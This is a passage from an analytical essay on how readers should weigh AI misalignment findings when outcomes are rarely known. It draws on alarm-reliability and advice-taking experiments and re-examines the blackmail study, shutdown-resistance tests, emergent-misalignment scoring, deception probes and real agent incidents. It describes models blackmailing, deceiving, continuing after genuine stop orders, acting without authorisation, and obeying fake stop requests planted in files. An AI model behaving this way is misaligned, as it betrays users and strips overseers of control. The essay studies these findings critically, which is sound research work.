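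The hint worked quickly and then wore off. In the first 50 rolls, students who had received it predicted the likelier colour 83% of the time, compared with 77% for the others. Seeing the results had no clear effect at first, but in the last 50 rolls the students who saw them chose the likelier colour 87% of the time, compared with 78% for those who did not. The students had known the odds from the beginning, so the results could not have taught them anything about those. Newell and colleagues think that feedback gradually led some people to try other strategies until they found the best one. In an earlier experiment they cite, the improvement became significant only after 100 or more predictions.

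Money may have made little difference in this experiment because the sums were so small. Over 300 rolls, always predicting the more likely colour would earn about $4.20 on average, while matching would earn about $3.48. Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, found that payment, feedback and long training each moved people from matching towards the best strategy.

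Some people match for reasons that have little to do with the payoff. Newell and colleagues describe a participant in a 1955 experiment who found it easy to win on the side that paid off more often and thought that "the real skill comes in winning on the right", which paid off only 30% of the time. Another explanation they discuss is that people, unprompted, tend to make a set of predictions that resembles the odds, such as seven greens and three reds for ten rolls.

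These explanations all require a series of predictions. A person who bets on a single roll has to say green or red, and can't divide that one prediction to match a 70% chance of green.

### One finding, judged once

A reader deciding whether to act on one misalignment finding can't respond to 30% of it. She could toss a weighted coin, but she would still make only one decision, and an observer couldn't tell it from an ordinary choice. If 30% of readers act on a finding, that figure doesn't show how any one of them responds to warnings in general.

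Readers can also respond by degrees, for instance by becoming a little more worried, which is not matching either. Participants in Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' seasonal forecast experiment offered more for protection when the danger was more likely, which is sensible because protection is worth more then.

A split among readers can arise without any of them matching or disagreeing about the evidence. Suppose ministers in ten countries read about the blackmail study, and each decides once whether to pay for independent testing of AI models. All ten think there is a 30% chance that the finding points to a real danger, and that testing would prevent the harm if so. But they disagree about how bad the harm would be compared with the cost of testing. Each should act if the chance of danger is above a personal threshold:

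$$\text{threshold} = \frac{\text{cost of acting}}{\text{loss if the danger is real and the minister does not act}}$$

| Ministers | Loss compared with the cost of testing | Threshold | Acts at 30%? | Acts at 24%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 times | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| B | 5 times | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 4 times | 25% | Yes | No |
| D | 2.5 times | 40% | No | No |
| E to J | twice or less | 50% or more | No | No |

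Each of the ten ministers applies a fixed rule to one decision, and three of them pay for testing. An observer who knew only that all ten gave the danger a 30% chance, and that 30% of them acted, might mistake this for probability matching. The two percentages agree here because of the thresholds chosen for the example, but they would agree for any shared probability if people's thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

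Suppose that researchers discredit another finding from the same source, and every minister's estimate falls from 30% to 24%, as the error-correction rule would predict with a rate of 0.2. All ten ministers lose the same amount of trust, but only minister C changes her mind. If all ten had shared a threshold of 25%, the same small loss of trust would have reversed every decision. So a fall in how many readers act on a warning is a poor guide to how much trust the source has lost, unless researchers also ask readers how likely they think the danger is.

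Such differences may also explain some of the split in the chemical plant. The points were the same for everyone, but students may have weighed the two errors differently. At a PPV of 0.5, a student who minded a missed fault slightly more than needless rework would have had reason to respond to every alarm, and one who wanted more time for arithmetic would have had reason to ignore them all. This explanation is less convincing at 0.1, because the student who complied with nearly every alarm would have had to consider a missed fault at least nine times as bad as needless rework.

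Journalists are the readers most likely to have something like a response rate, since an editor may see dozens of AI warnings and run some of them. But an editor who runs a quarter of them isn't necessarily matching. Matching is wasteful when a person can't tell true alarms from false ones, but an editor can read the paper and call the researchers. Suppose that 25 of 100 warnings are true and both kinds of error are equally bad. An editor who runs none of them is right 75 times, and one who runs 25 at random is right 62.5 times on average. If she chooses 25 carefully and 15 of them are true, she is right 80 times, more often than if she ran all of them or none. Editors who do this well should cover some warnings and skip others, even if their trust in the field hasn't fallen.

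### Acting on a belief without further feedback

The students in the chemical plant kept ignoring unreliable alarms after the buzzer stopped, and the differences between the groups grew from the first test block to the second. Once they had learned how reliable the alarm was, they could keep acting on that knowledge without seeing each false alarm exposed.

Manzey and colleagues deliberately gave their students both experience and a description, so the experiment can't show whether either would have been enough alone. It also covered less than half an hour, with an alarm whose reliability did not change. In the die experiments, people who already knew the odds made better use of them when they saw the outcomes, so feedback can improve how people act on a belief, even though they will act on it without feedback.

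For a reader of AI research, then, a lack of feedback protects a source's reputation only if she has not already made up her mind about it. A reader who already believes AI warnings are usually wrong, with or without good grounds, can dismiss each new one without learning how any of them turned out, and she may keep doing so after the warnings improve. If the experimenters had made the alarm more accurate halfway through the test without telling anyone, the students who were ignoring it would have had little chance of noticing.

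## What can confirm or refute a misalignment finding

The experimenters decided in advance which containers in the chemical plant were faulty, so each red light was right or wrong from the moment it came on, although the students could not see which. For a misalignment finding, there is often no predetermined answer that anyone can look up.

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, gives the basic form of a behavioural claim about an AI system: in setting *S*, according to evaluator *E*, behaviour *B* occurs at rate *p*. In the blackmail study, *S* was the fictional company, *B* was the threat to expose the affair, and *p* was 96% for Claude Opus 4. *E* was whatever procedure was used to classify emails as threats. The claim describes a tendency under test conditions and does not predict that an event will happen at a particular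 time.

To predict real incidents from the finding, someone has to estimate how often models in use face a situation like the test. Suppose companies give AI agents 100 million tasks a year, and one task in a billion resembles the test. If every model behaved as Claude Opus 4 did, we would expect about 0.1 blackmail attempts a year, with a 38% chance of seeing none in ten years. The finding could therefore be entirely accurate even if no attempt occurred for a decade.

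### Four meanings of "false"

People who call a misalignment finding a false alarm can mean any of four things.

| What is wrong | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad measurement | The scoring counted harmless answers as misaligned | Scoring the same answers again |
| Innocent cause | The model ignored a request because its instructions conflicted | Changing the instructions and repeating the test |
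| Test-only behaviour | The model blackmails people in a fictional company and nowhere else | Tests that look like real work, or records of real work |
| No harm | The disaster people feared does not happen | Time, if the warning gave a date |

Only the last of these matches the laboratory definition. The other three are about the research, so researchers can investigate them without waiting for a disaster. A finding can also be false in one way and true in another. For example, a test might correctly measure a model's behaviour, and that behaviour might be dangerous, even if the researchers misunderstand its cause.

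### Waiting for the harm

Some public warnings can be checked once a predicted date has passed. In 1990, the business consultant Iben Browning predicted a large earthquake on the New Madrid fault in the central United States around 3 December. Within days of that date, anyone could see that it had not happened. A forecast that a climate disaster will happen by a certain year can fail in the same way.

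How much a quiet period should lower a person's belief in a danger depends on how likely the harm was to have appeared by then. Let *P* be her probability that the danger is real, and *q* the chance that a real danger would have caused visible harm by now. If there could be no such harm without the danger, her new probability after a quiet period is:

$$\frac{P\,(1-q)}{1-P\,q}$$

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a danger is real. If the warning gave a date by which a real danger would almost certainly have struck (*q* = 0.95), she should lower her estimate to about 2% once that date passes quietly. If the warning gave no date, and a real danger has only a 10% chance of appearing in any given year, she should lower it to about 28% after one quiet year and about 20% after five. If she drops to 2% after the first year, she has treated an undated warning as a dated one. If developers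 respond to the finding by training the behaviour away, *q* is even smaller, and a quiet period is even weaker evidence against the warning.

The writer Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a "warning shot", an incident in which an AI system attempts something harmful and fails, can't settle anything, although some people say they will take AI risk seriously once one has happened. Gwern's reason is that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happened, so anyone who doubts the risk can call the incident a minor bug that the developers have since patched. Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users. Because Sydney couldn't carry out its threats, people found them funny, set them to music and made memes of them.

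Gwern expects most early failures to look incompetent, because the systems will be trying to do real harm before they are capable of it. He compares them to the near misses of the Cold War, which some people see as proof that nuclear war was close and others as proof that it was never going to happen. Reports on industrial accidents likewise tend to describe a series of earlier faults that people got used to because they had no immediate consequences.

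Under the error-correction rule, two readers can update in opposite directions after the same event if they interpret it differently. Suppose both think that half of a source's warnings are true, and both learn at a rate of 0.2. If one counts Sydney's threats as a real danger and the other counts them as a false alarm, the first reader's estimate rises to 60% and the second's falls to 40%.

Gwern's argument is weaker against people who say in advance what would convince them than against people who never do. Gupta and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose an explanation for a model's behaviour also state what evidence would prove it wrong. A sceptic could likewise state what event she would count as a warning shot. She would then have to accept an event that met her description, though she might have described one that happens only when it is too late.

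### What checking did to the cry-wolf effect

People who can't wait for an outcome may be able to check the warning instead. Students could not examine a container in the chemical plant experiment described so far, but Manzey and colleagues ran three more experiments in which they could.

In the first of these, with 80 students, a student who saw a red light could open a menu, select the container and look at an image of its heat distribution. The image was always accurate. A check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not do the arithmetic that also earned points.

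Students who could check their alarms rarely ignored most of them. When students could not check, 12 of the 23 whose alarms had a PPV of 0.1 or 0.3 ignored nearly all of them. When they could, none of the 32 students at those levels did, and only two ignored more than half in the second block. Checking was the most common response at every PPV from 0.1 to 0.7. Students with the least reliable alarms made the best decisions, responding correctly to 98% of their alarms. Students whose alarms were true nine times in ten responded correctly to 87%, because they often complied without checking.

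At a PPV of 0.1, checking this diligently probably lost students more points than it gained them. Ignoring every alarm is right 90% of the time, so being right 98% of the time gains about 13 points across the roughly 42 alarms in a block. But students with a PPV of 0.5 or less completed about 14 fewer arithmetic problems per block than students who could not check, which lost them about 21 points at 1.5 points each. Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking". They noticed that students with a PPV of 0.9 readily accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container, whereas students with a PPV of 0.1 would not accept a 10% risk of passing a faulty one, even though the penalty for either mistake was two points. They suggest that the story about running a chemical plant may have made a missed fault seem worse.

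In the next experiment, with 60 students, each check required two measurements and took about 14 seconds. Students checked slightly less overall, but the pattern was the same, and only three ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

The last experiment went back to the simpler check but gave another 60 students a third task, replacing the coolant in a set of tanks. The cry-wolf effect returned for the least reliable alarms. At a PPV of 0.1, students ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. At 0.3, checking was still the most common response. At 0.7, most students complied without checking.

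For readers of AI research, the result about workload is probably more useful than the one about effort. A policymaker with twenty other subjects to follow is much like the students with three tasks, and the experiment suggests that she will dismiss a source she considers unreliable even when she could check what it says. The students tolerated an increase from eight to 14 seconds, but checking a misalignment finding takes days or weeks of skilled work, so the experiment doesn't show that readers would make the effort.

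The check was also perfect, because one look at the image gave the student all the information she needed. Nobody can check a misalignment finding that thoroughly. Rescoring a model's answers can expose bad measurement, but it can't show why the model gave them. Even an experiment that identifies the cause in a test doesn't show whether the model behaves the same way in real use.

### Scoring the same answers again

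Gupta and colleagues tested the measurements behind findings of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving harmful answers on other topics too. Researchers usually have a second language model, called a judge, score each answer, and they count an answer as misaligned if its score is past some threshold.

Gupta and colleagues rescored existing model answers, varying the judge, the way of combining scores, and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted. When they used one score per answer, the misalignment rate for the same answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and whether scores on the threshold counted.

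Whether a score exactly at the threshold counts as misaligned can matter, because judges may favour round numbers. Suppose the threshold is 30 out of 100, and a judge scores 4% of answers below 30 and another 9% at exactly 30. The misalignment rate is 4% if the rule is "below 30" and 13% if it is "30 or below". A journalist could report either number accurately, and a reader who saw both might conclude that the earlier study was wrong or that the model had changed.

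Researchers also trained a model on odd but harmless material. When the material was unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of the model's coherent answers counted as misaligned, and when it was toilet humour and similar material, 4.52% did. Anyone who finds a rate of 6% after training on bad examples therefore needs a comparison of this kind before blaming the content of the examples.

An automatic score can also agree closely with human judgement when the test is faulty. DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios for measuring whether models deceive people, has a reported 97.1% agreement between its automatic scores and human judgement. But Gupta and colleagues found that in 27 of the scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out a fact the model was supposed to be lying about. One prompt asked for a summer school flyer advertising guaranteed overseas internships, but only the judge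 was told that the internships did not exist.

Gupta and colleagues also found false alarms in the strict laboratory sense. They tested two existing deception probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on texts that were all honest. The probes signalled deception 87% to 100% of the time on texts such as sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, and an actor reciting a line. On translations and paraphrases of deceptive lines, the false alarm rates were below 36%. The researchers knew that every text was honest, so it was as clear as in the chemical plant whether an alarm was false.

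None of this disproves emergent misalignment, and Gupta and colleagues don't claim that it does. A rate of 3.7% rather than 12.9% may still matter if millions of people use the model. But readers can't compare rates between studies unless the researchers scored the answers in the same way.

### Why the models kept working

The best-known dispute over whether a finding has an innocent cause concerns shutdown resistance, in which an AI system prevents or evades its own shutdown. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) describes the main experiment in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the research group Palisade gave 13 models a series of maths problems to fetch one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The experimenters counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

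The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Clarifying that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task reduced Grok 4's rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when Grok 4 was told to put shutdown above everything else.

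The interpretability team at Google DeepMind then tried to find out why the models resisted shutdown. According to Thorstad, the team told three leading models that they could allow the shutdown by carrying on and requesting the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also stayed at zero when the models were told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted most in that version.

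Gupta and colleagues conclude that ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task explain much of the original behaviour. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, offer a harmless comparison in their critique *Lessons from a Chimp*. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, would sometimes recommend one and sometimes the other. They consider this formally equivalent to wavering between a maths task and a shutdown command, but nobody would call the dessert case a threat to humanity.

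In online discussion, a member of Schlatter's team agreed with much of this. He said they had never claimed the models had a drive to survive, and that they too thought the models were mainly trying to complete the task. But he disagreed about how much can be concluded from results with clearer instructions. Someone who searches long enough can probably find wording that removes almost any behaviour, so it also matters how hard researchers had to look for the wording that produced it. He said his team had found the effect on roughly its second attempt, but accepted that outsiders could not know this.

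People still disagree about what the warning was. One of the oldest arguments for AI risk, which Thorstad sets out and criticises, is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it has been switched off. People who hold this view see a model that gets around a shutdown command to finish its maths problems as a small-scale example of what they warned about, whether or not the model cares about survival. People who feared an independent will to live can reasonably feel reassured by the DeepMind result, as can those who think the danger is manageable as long as a clear instruction is enough to stop it. The re-analysis therefore refutes the claim that the models have a will to live, but not the claim that they avoid shutdown to finish a task, and the headline "AI resists shutdown" covers both.

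Thorstad objects to using such results as evidence of catastrophe. The models in Schlatter's test weren't doing anything harmful, there was only one kind of task, and the resistance that remained after a clear instruction came largely from Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other twelve models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. This seems fair for models with clear instructions, but o3 and GPT-5 also resisted at first, and ordinary users often give unclear instructions.

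Anyone with some technical skill can examine the shutdown finding, unlike some other misalignment findings. A post on the blog of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes an attempt to replicate the shutdown test in a week. Its author concluded that apparent alignment failures sometimes have mundane causes, and next wanted to know whether the resistance would return under greater pressure and with unambiguous instructions.

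In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 supposedly decided to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and had to operate the website because the model couldn't browse the web. They add that the prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher encouraged the lie.

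### Behaviour outside the test

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to talk, recorded and counted Nim's signs and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him. Checking what the researchers had seen was enough to overturn the finding, without a failed prediction.

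Summerfield and colleagues see contrived scenarios, such as the forced choice in the blackmail study, as the comparable problem in AI research. Such a scenario shows that a model can produce blackmail, but gives little evidence of its propensity to do so or of how often blackmail would occur in the real world. They compare the model to an actor improvising a gangster on stage, whose convincing performance doesn't tell the audience how he behaves at home.

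One weakness of the analogy is that an AI agent can take real actions while playing a part. If a company gave a model access to its email and the model threatened an employee because it mistook the job for a drama, the employee would still have received a real threat. Summerfield and colleagues accept that even a model that schemes only when instructed could do harm, but they consider this much less worrying because people could tell such a model what to do.

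They also answer the objection that the stakes are too high to insist on careful methods. They argue that adjusting an assessment of the evidence according to how bad the outcome would be leads to groupthink. Gupta and colleagues similarly oppose describing preliminary evidence as settled, though they agree that it can justify monitoring, independent testing and incident reporting. When ministers decide whether to pay for testing, the size of the possible loss should affect how probable the danger must be before they act, but it should not raise the estimate of that probability. A researcher who inflates the estimate to persuade ministers to act may succeed the first time but look wrong later.

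Better tests can make the scenario more like real work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents at work and recorded how a model responded. Some of the recordings came from standard programming tests and others from developers' real conversations with an AI agent. Other models, acting as judges, found the tests built from real conversations significantly harder to recognise as tests. The agents could also check a digital signature to see whether the request came from the authorised operator.

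Across 63,000 trials with seven models, the agents failed to comply 0.8% of the time in one set of programming tasks, 3.6% in another, and 1.4% in the real conversations. Four of the models never failed to comply in the real conversations. Qwen 3.8 27B, a freely downloadable model, had the highest rate, 11.7%, in one of the sets of programming tasks.

Without the signature check, non-compliance in that set of tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5. But refusing an unverified request can be the right decision, since anyone might have planted it. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, and Qwen obeyed none. A test that counts every refusal as resistance would penalise Qwen's caution.

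An innocent cause doesn't explain all of the failures. In the real conversations, about 61% of the non-compliant responses, or roughly 180 of 21,000 trials, came after the agent had checked the signature and learned that it was genuine. Some of these agents said they wanted to finish the work first, but Biyani and colleagues caution that an agent's stated reason doesn't establish its motive.

This neither clearly confirms nor clearly refutes the earlier shutdown findings. The models are newer, the tasks are different, and the rates are mostly far below those that Schlatter's team first reported, though a few models still sometimes continue after a genuine order to stop. Low rates in 2026 also don't show that the 2025 rates were wrong, because developers may have trained the behaviour away, as Anthropic reported doing with blackmail. In the chemical plant, by contrast, a student could check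 whether the warning light was right, because a faulty container stayed faulty until the check.

### Incidents as late outcomes

By 2026, some AI agents had acted without authorisation outside constructed tests, as in the server break-in that Anthropic disclosed and the attack on the matplotlib volunteer. These incidents are the closest readers have come to seeing an outcome that could confirm or refute the warnings. But they came long after many of the warnings and did little harm, and none repeated the blackmail scenario.

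An incident supports a finding to the extent that it was more likely to happen if the finding was right than if it was wrong. Suppose a reader puts a 30% probability on the claim that AI models will pursue goals nobody gave them. She thinks a break-in to some server within a year has a 60% chance if the claim is true, and a 40% chance if models are merely careless in pursuing the tasks people set them. If she hears of such a break-in, she should move from 30% to about 39%. If she instead hears that a model blackmailed a real engineer, and she thought this had a 10% chance if the claim is true and a 1% chance if models are merely careless, she should move from 30% to about 81%.

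The break-in is much weaker evidence because carelessness explains it nearly as well. The dispute over whether such behaviour has an innocent cause therefore continues outside the laboratory. An agent that exploits a flaw to finish its job raises the same question as one that dodges a shutdown to finish its maths. The incident does count against the view that models only do such things in fictional companies, even if the agent was just trying too hard.

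People have already drawn different lessons. Lynch and colleagues cite the matplotlib attack alongside their own early warnings, while Anthropic played down the impact of its incidents. Both can be right, since Lynch and colleagues are describing what may happen and Anthropic is describing what has happened. But a reader could take the first as confirming the warnings and the second as a sign that they were overblown. Anthropic had also issued some of the warnings and reported the outcomes itself. In the laboratory study, this would be like having the company that made the plant's alarm tell the students which containers were faulty.

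## How people judge a source when they never learn who was right

People who never find out whether a warning was right still decide whom to believe. They can compare what a source says with their own opinions and trust it more when the two agree. If readers do this, a warning they disagree with can make them trust its source less as soon as they read it, before anyone has shown the warning to be false.

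### Agreement in place of an outcome

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, studied how people learn which advisers to trust, with and without feedback on whether answers were right. In their first experiment, 46 people each made 500 judgements. Two boxes of dots appeared for 160 milliseconds, and the participant chose the one that seemed to hold more and rated how sure they were. On most trials a virtual adviser, with a photograph and a voice, then gave an opinion, and the participant could revise the answer. The computer adjusted the difficulty so that everyone would be right about 70% of the time without help.

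Two of the four advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. One adviser in each pair was well calibrated, meaning it was always right when it claimed to be sure. All four claimed to be sure equally often, so participants could not tell them apart by that alone. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The other half had about 100 encounters with each adviser without learning which answers were right.

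Participants rated the accurate and the well-calibrated advisers as more competent, and changed their answers more after hearing from them. Pescetelli and Yeung found no significant difference between participants who received feedback and those who didn't. With only 23 people in each group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from feedback. Among people without feedback, the effects on competence ratings narrowly missed significance, but the effects on their answers were significant. They had learned something about the advisers, though perhaps less than the people with feedback.

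They could do this because accurate people tend to agree with each other. Suppose a participant is right with probability *a* and an adviser with probability *b*, and their mistakes are independent. With only two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement rate} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

A participant who is right 70% of the time agrees with an adviser who is right 80% of the time on 62% of questions (56% where both are right and 6% where both are wrong). With an adviser who is right 60% of the time, she agrees on 54%. She can therefore notice that the better adviser agrees with her more often without seeing a correct answer. But the difference is small enough that, over 100 encounters with each adviser, roughly one participant in eight would by chance find that the worse one had agreed more often.

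The formula also shows that this method fails for people who are right half the time or less. Someone who is right half the time agrees with every adviser, good or bad, half the time. Someone who is right only 30% of the time agrees with the 80% adviser on 38% of trials and with the 60% adviser on 46%, so she will trust the worse one. The dot-counters had good reason to rely on their own judgement because they were right well over half the time, but nobody knows how often the average reader is right about the dangers of AI.

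Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people also take into account how sure they were of their own answer. If a participant is 95% sure and the adviser contradicts her, she should give the adviser a 5% chance of being right. If she is only 55% sure, she should give the adviser a 45% chance. That probability can replace the missing outcome in the error-correction rule. With a learning rate of 0.2 and an initial trust of 80%, being contradicted lowers her trust to 65% in the first case and 73% in the second.

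A reader who is 90% sure that AI blackmail will never happen outside a test can use that belief to judge a source that warns about it. She enters 0.1 as the outcome, and her trust in the source falls from 80% to 66%. If somebody had proved the warning false, her trust would have fallen to 64%.

### Advisers who share a participant's mistakes

People often make the same mistakes because they read the same things. In a second experiment, again with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung varied how much each adviser's mistakes overlapped with the participant's. The table shows how often each adviser agreed with the participant in ten typical encounters, seven in which the participant was right and three in which the participant was wrong.

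| Adviser | Agreed when participant was right | Agreed when participant was wrong | Adviser's accuracy | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often agrees | 6.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Accurate, often disagrees | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, often agrees | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, often disagrees | 4.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 60% | 60% |

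The inaccurate adviser who often agreed did so slightly more often when the participant was wrong than when she was right. Agreement should therefore have lowered her confidence from 70% to about 69%, and disagreement should have raised it to 75%.

People without feedback rated advisers who often agreed with them as more competent, and their ratings showed no sign that they could tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. People with feedback gave the most weight to accuracy, but they also gave higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them more.

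An adviser with only 60% accuracy looked good to participants because it shared many of their mistakes. Participants were right about 70% of the time, so if the adviser's mistakes had been independent of theirs, it would have agreed with them 54% of the time. It agreed 80% of the time. An independent adviser with 80% accuracy would have agreed 62% of the time, and an infallible one about 70%. The high agreement rate was therefore a clue that the adviser shared their errors, but participants seem to have taken it as a sign of competence.

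An adviser's accuracy had a small effect on how far people without feedback moved their answers. This could be explained by people giving more weight to agreement when they are confident, because they are usually surer when they are right, which is when an accurate adviser mostly agrees with them. In an earlier version of the paper, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) applied simple learning rules to the participants' actual choices. A rule that only counted agreements could barely distinguish accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, while a rule that weighted each agreement by the participant's confidence could.

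The third experiment tested the role of confidence. Its three advisers were each right 70% of the time and agreed with participants 58% of the time, but one agreed more when participants were sure, one agreed more when they were unsure, and one ignored their confidence. The 23 people without feedback gave the highest ratings to the adviser that agreed more when they were sure. The 25 with feedback preferred the one that agreed more when they were unsure, which makes sense because its advice was more informative. The evidence for the first preference is thin, because it was clear only in comparison with the adviser that ignored confidence. The difference from the adviser that agreed more when participants were unsure was not significant.

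Pescetelli and Yeung then simulated whole populations that learned in this way. When the simulated people were unbiased, they came to trust one another according to accuracy. When half leaned towards one answer and half towards the other, and feedback was rare, each half came to trust its own members more. These biases lasted if people sought advice from those they trusted, but faded if they met partners at random. The simulations show what would happen if everyone followed the learning rule, but not that real readers follow it.

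### Whom people choose to ask

*Exploring Social Metacognition* (Jaquiery, 2021), an Oxford doctoral thesis from the same laboratory, tested whether people also prefer to ask advisers who agree with them. In one dot-counting experiment, 50 people who got no feedback had two advisers who were right equally often. The first agreed with them about 77% of the time and the second about 52%. When participants could choose between the two, they chose the first 61% of the time.

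This preference is real but modest. Participants most commonly picked both advisers about equally often, and the 61% came from a minority who nearly all leaned the same way. Participants had a stronger preference for whichever adviser was at the top of the screen, picking that one 66% of the time. Jaquiery suspects that some of them had stopped paying much attention.

In a second task, people judged whether historical events had happened before or after a given date. Those without feedback again preferred the adviser who agreed with them more, but Jaquiery later found that each adviser had always appeared in the same position on the screen, which could explain part of the result. When one adviser agreed more and the other was more accurate, people without feedback did not prefer the one who agreed more in either task.

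Jaquiery ran two dot-counting experiments, with 24 people in the laboratory and 50 online, in which one adviser agreed more often when participants were sure of their answers and the other when they were unsure. The laboratory group showed no convincing preference. Online participants picked the first adviser 47% of the time, and nearly all those with a marked preference favoured the second. Jaquiery finds moderate evidence that people use agreement to judge advisers when they have no feedback, but concludes that agreement weighted by confidence is unlikely to be the main explanation for whom they trust.

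Both studies used dozens or hundreds of small, unrelated questions, so an adviser could agree with a participant on one and disagree on the next. A reader of AI research usually has a single opinion about AI danger and applies it to every finding, so ten findings from the same laboratory don't give her ten independent tests of whether she agrees with it. If she is wrong about AI danger, she will be wrong about most of them.

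### Why an unlikely report counts against the reporter

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, model how a rational reader judges a newspaper. In one example, a newspaper reports a successful cold-fusion experiment. A reader who thinks cold fusion is very unlikely will infer that the newspaper probably has poor information or poor judgement. Her inference is rational even though she can't test the claim, because careless newspapers print more unlikely stories than careful ones.

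In their model, a high-quality source always knows the truth, and an ordinary one is right with probability *π*. Let *θ* be the reader's prior for the claim. If both kinds of source report honestly what they believe, the report is more likely or less likely to come from the high-quality one according to the ratio:

$$\frac{\text{chance that a high-quality source reports the claim}}{\text{chance that an ordinary source reports it}} = \frac{\theta}{\theta\pi + (1-\theta)(1-\pi)}$$

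The denominator is the agreement formula again, with the reader's prior in place of her accuracy. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that cold fusion works, high-quality newspapers are always right, and ordinary ones are right 80% of the time. The ratio is then 0.01/0.206, or about 0.05, so an ordinary newspaper is about 20 times as likely as a high-quality one to have reported that cold fusion works.

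Gentzkow and Shapiro use this result to explain why news outlets might slant their reports towards what their customers already believe. Suppose readers are 70% sure that something is safe, and an ordinary outlet's information is right 80% of the time. In their model, if readers never learn the truth, the outlet reports "safe" about 21% of the time when its information points to danger. If readers always learn the truth, the outlet reports honestly. The model therefore predicts little slant in weather forecasts and sports predictions, and more in coverage of foreign wars or climate science, where readers learn the truth late or never. Research on AI misalignment is more like the second group.

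People do judge sources roughly as the model predicts. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a 1979 experiment in which people rated studies of the death penalty as more convincing and better done when the results supported their own views. They also cite an experiment in which scientists judged research on a controversial question in much the same way. In one survey, nearly 30% of American conservatives but less than 15% of liberals said they could believe all or most of what Fox News said. For National Public Radio, the figures were less than 20% of conservatives and more than 35% of liberals. The survey is ambiguous, since the news people follow may partly shape their opinions.

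Psychologists usually cite the death penalty experiment as evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that the results fit a rational reader equally well. One way to tell the two explanations apart is to ask people about the claim as well as the source. A rational reader who is told something unlikely should trust the source less but still think the claim somewhat more likely than she did before.

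### Two readers and one unresolved alarm

In a simplified example with invented numbers, every source is either good or poor. A good source sounds an alarm exactly when there is a danger. A poor source sounds an alarm at random half the time, whether or not there is a danger. Two readers both think a new source is equally likely to be good or poor. They differ only in their prior for the danger, which is 0.1 for the sceptic and 0.6 for the believer.

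In 200 such cases, 100 with a good source and 100 with a poor one, the sceptic expects 10 real dangers in each group. The good sources sound 10 alarms, all true, and the poor ones sound 50, of which 5 happen to be true. So when the sceptic hears an alarm, the chance that it came from a good source is 10 in 60, and the chance that the danger is real is 15 in 60. For the believer, the good sources sound 60 alarms and the poor ones sound 50, and 30 of those 50 are true.

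| | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Danger, before the alarm | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Trust in the source, before the alarm | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trust after one unresolved alarm | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Danger after one unresolved alarm | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Trust if the alarm proves true | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Trust if the alarm proves false | 0 | 0 |

If the two readers learn the outcome, they end up trusting the source equally, whatever they thought at first. Until then, they disagree about the source because they disagree about the danger. The sceptic has lost two-thirds of her trust in the source, although nobody has shown that the alarm was false, and it may well be true.

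The sceptic is also more worried than before. If she is a minister who would pay for testing when the chance of danger is above 0.20, the alarm has persuaded her to act. Suppose the same source then warns her of an unrelated danger, which she also gives a prior of 0.1. If she still trusted the source at 0.50, the warning would raise her estimate to 0.25 again, but at a trust of 0.17 it raises it only to 0.13, so she does nothing. This isn't a cry-wolf effect, because there were no false alarms, though an observer who saw her act on the first warning and ignore the second might well conclude that false alarms had made her stop listening.

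The gap between the two readers' trust in the source grows with more unresolved alarms. The table shows their trust after a series of alarms about separate dangers, each with the same priors as the first.

| Unresolved alarms | Sceptic's trust | Believer's trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
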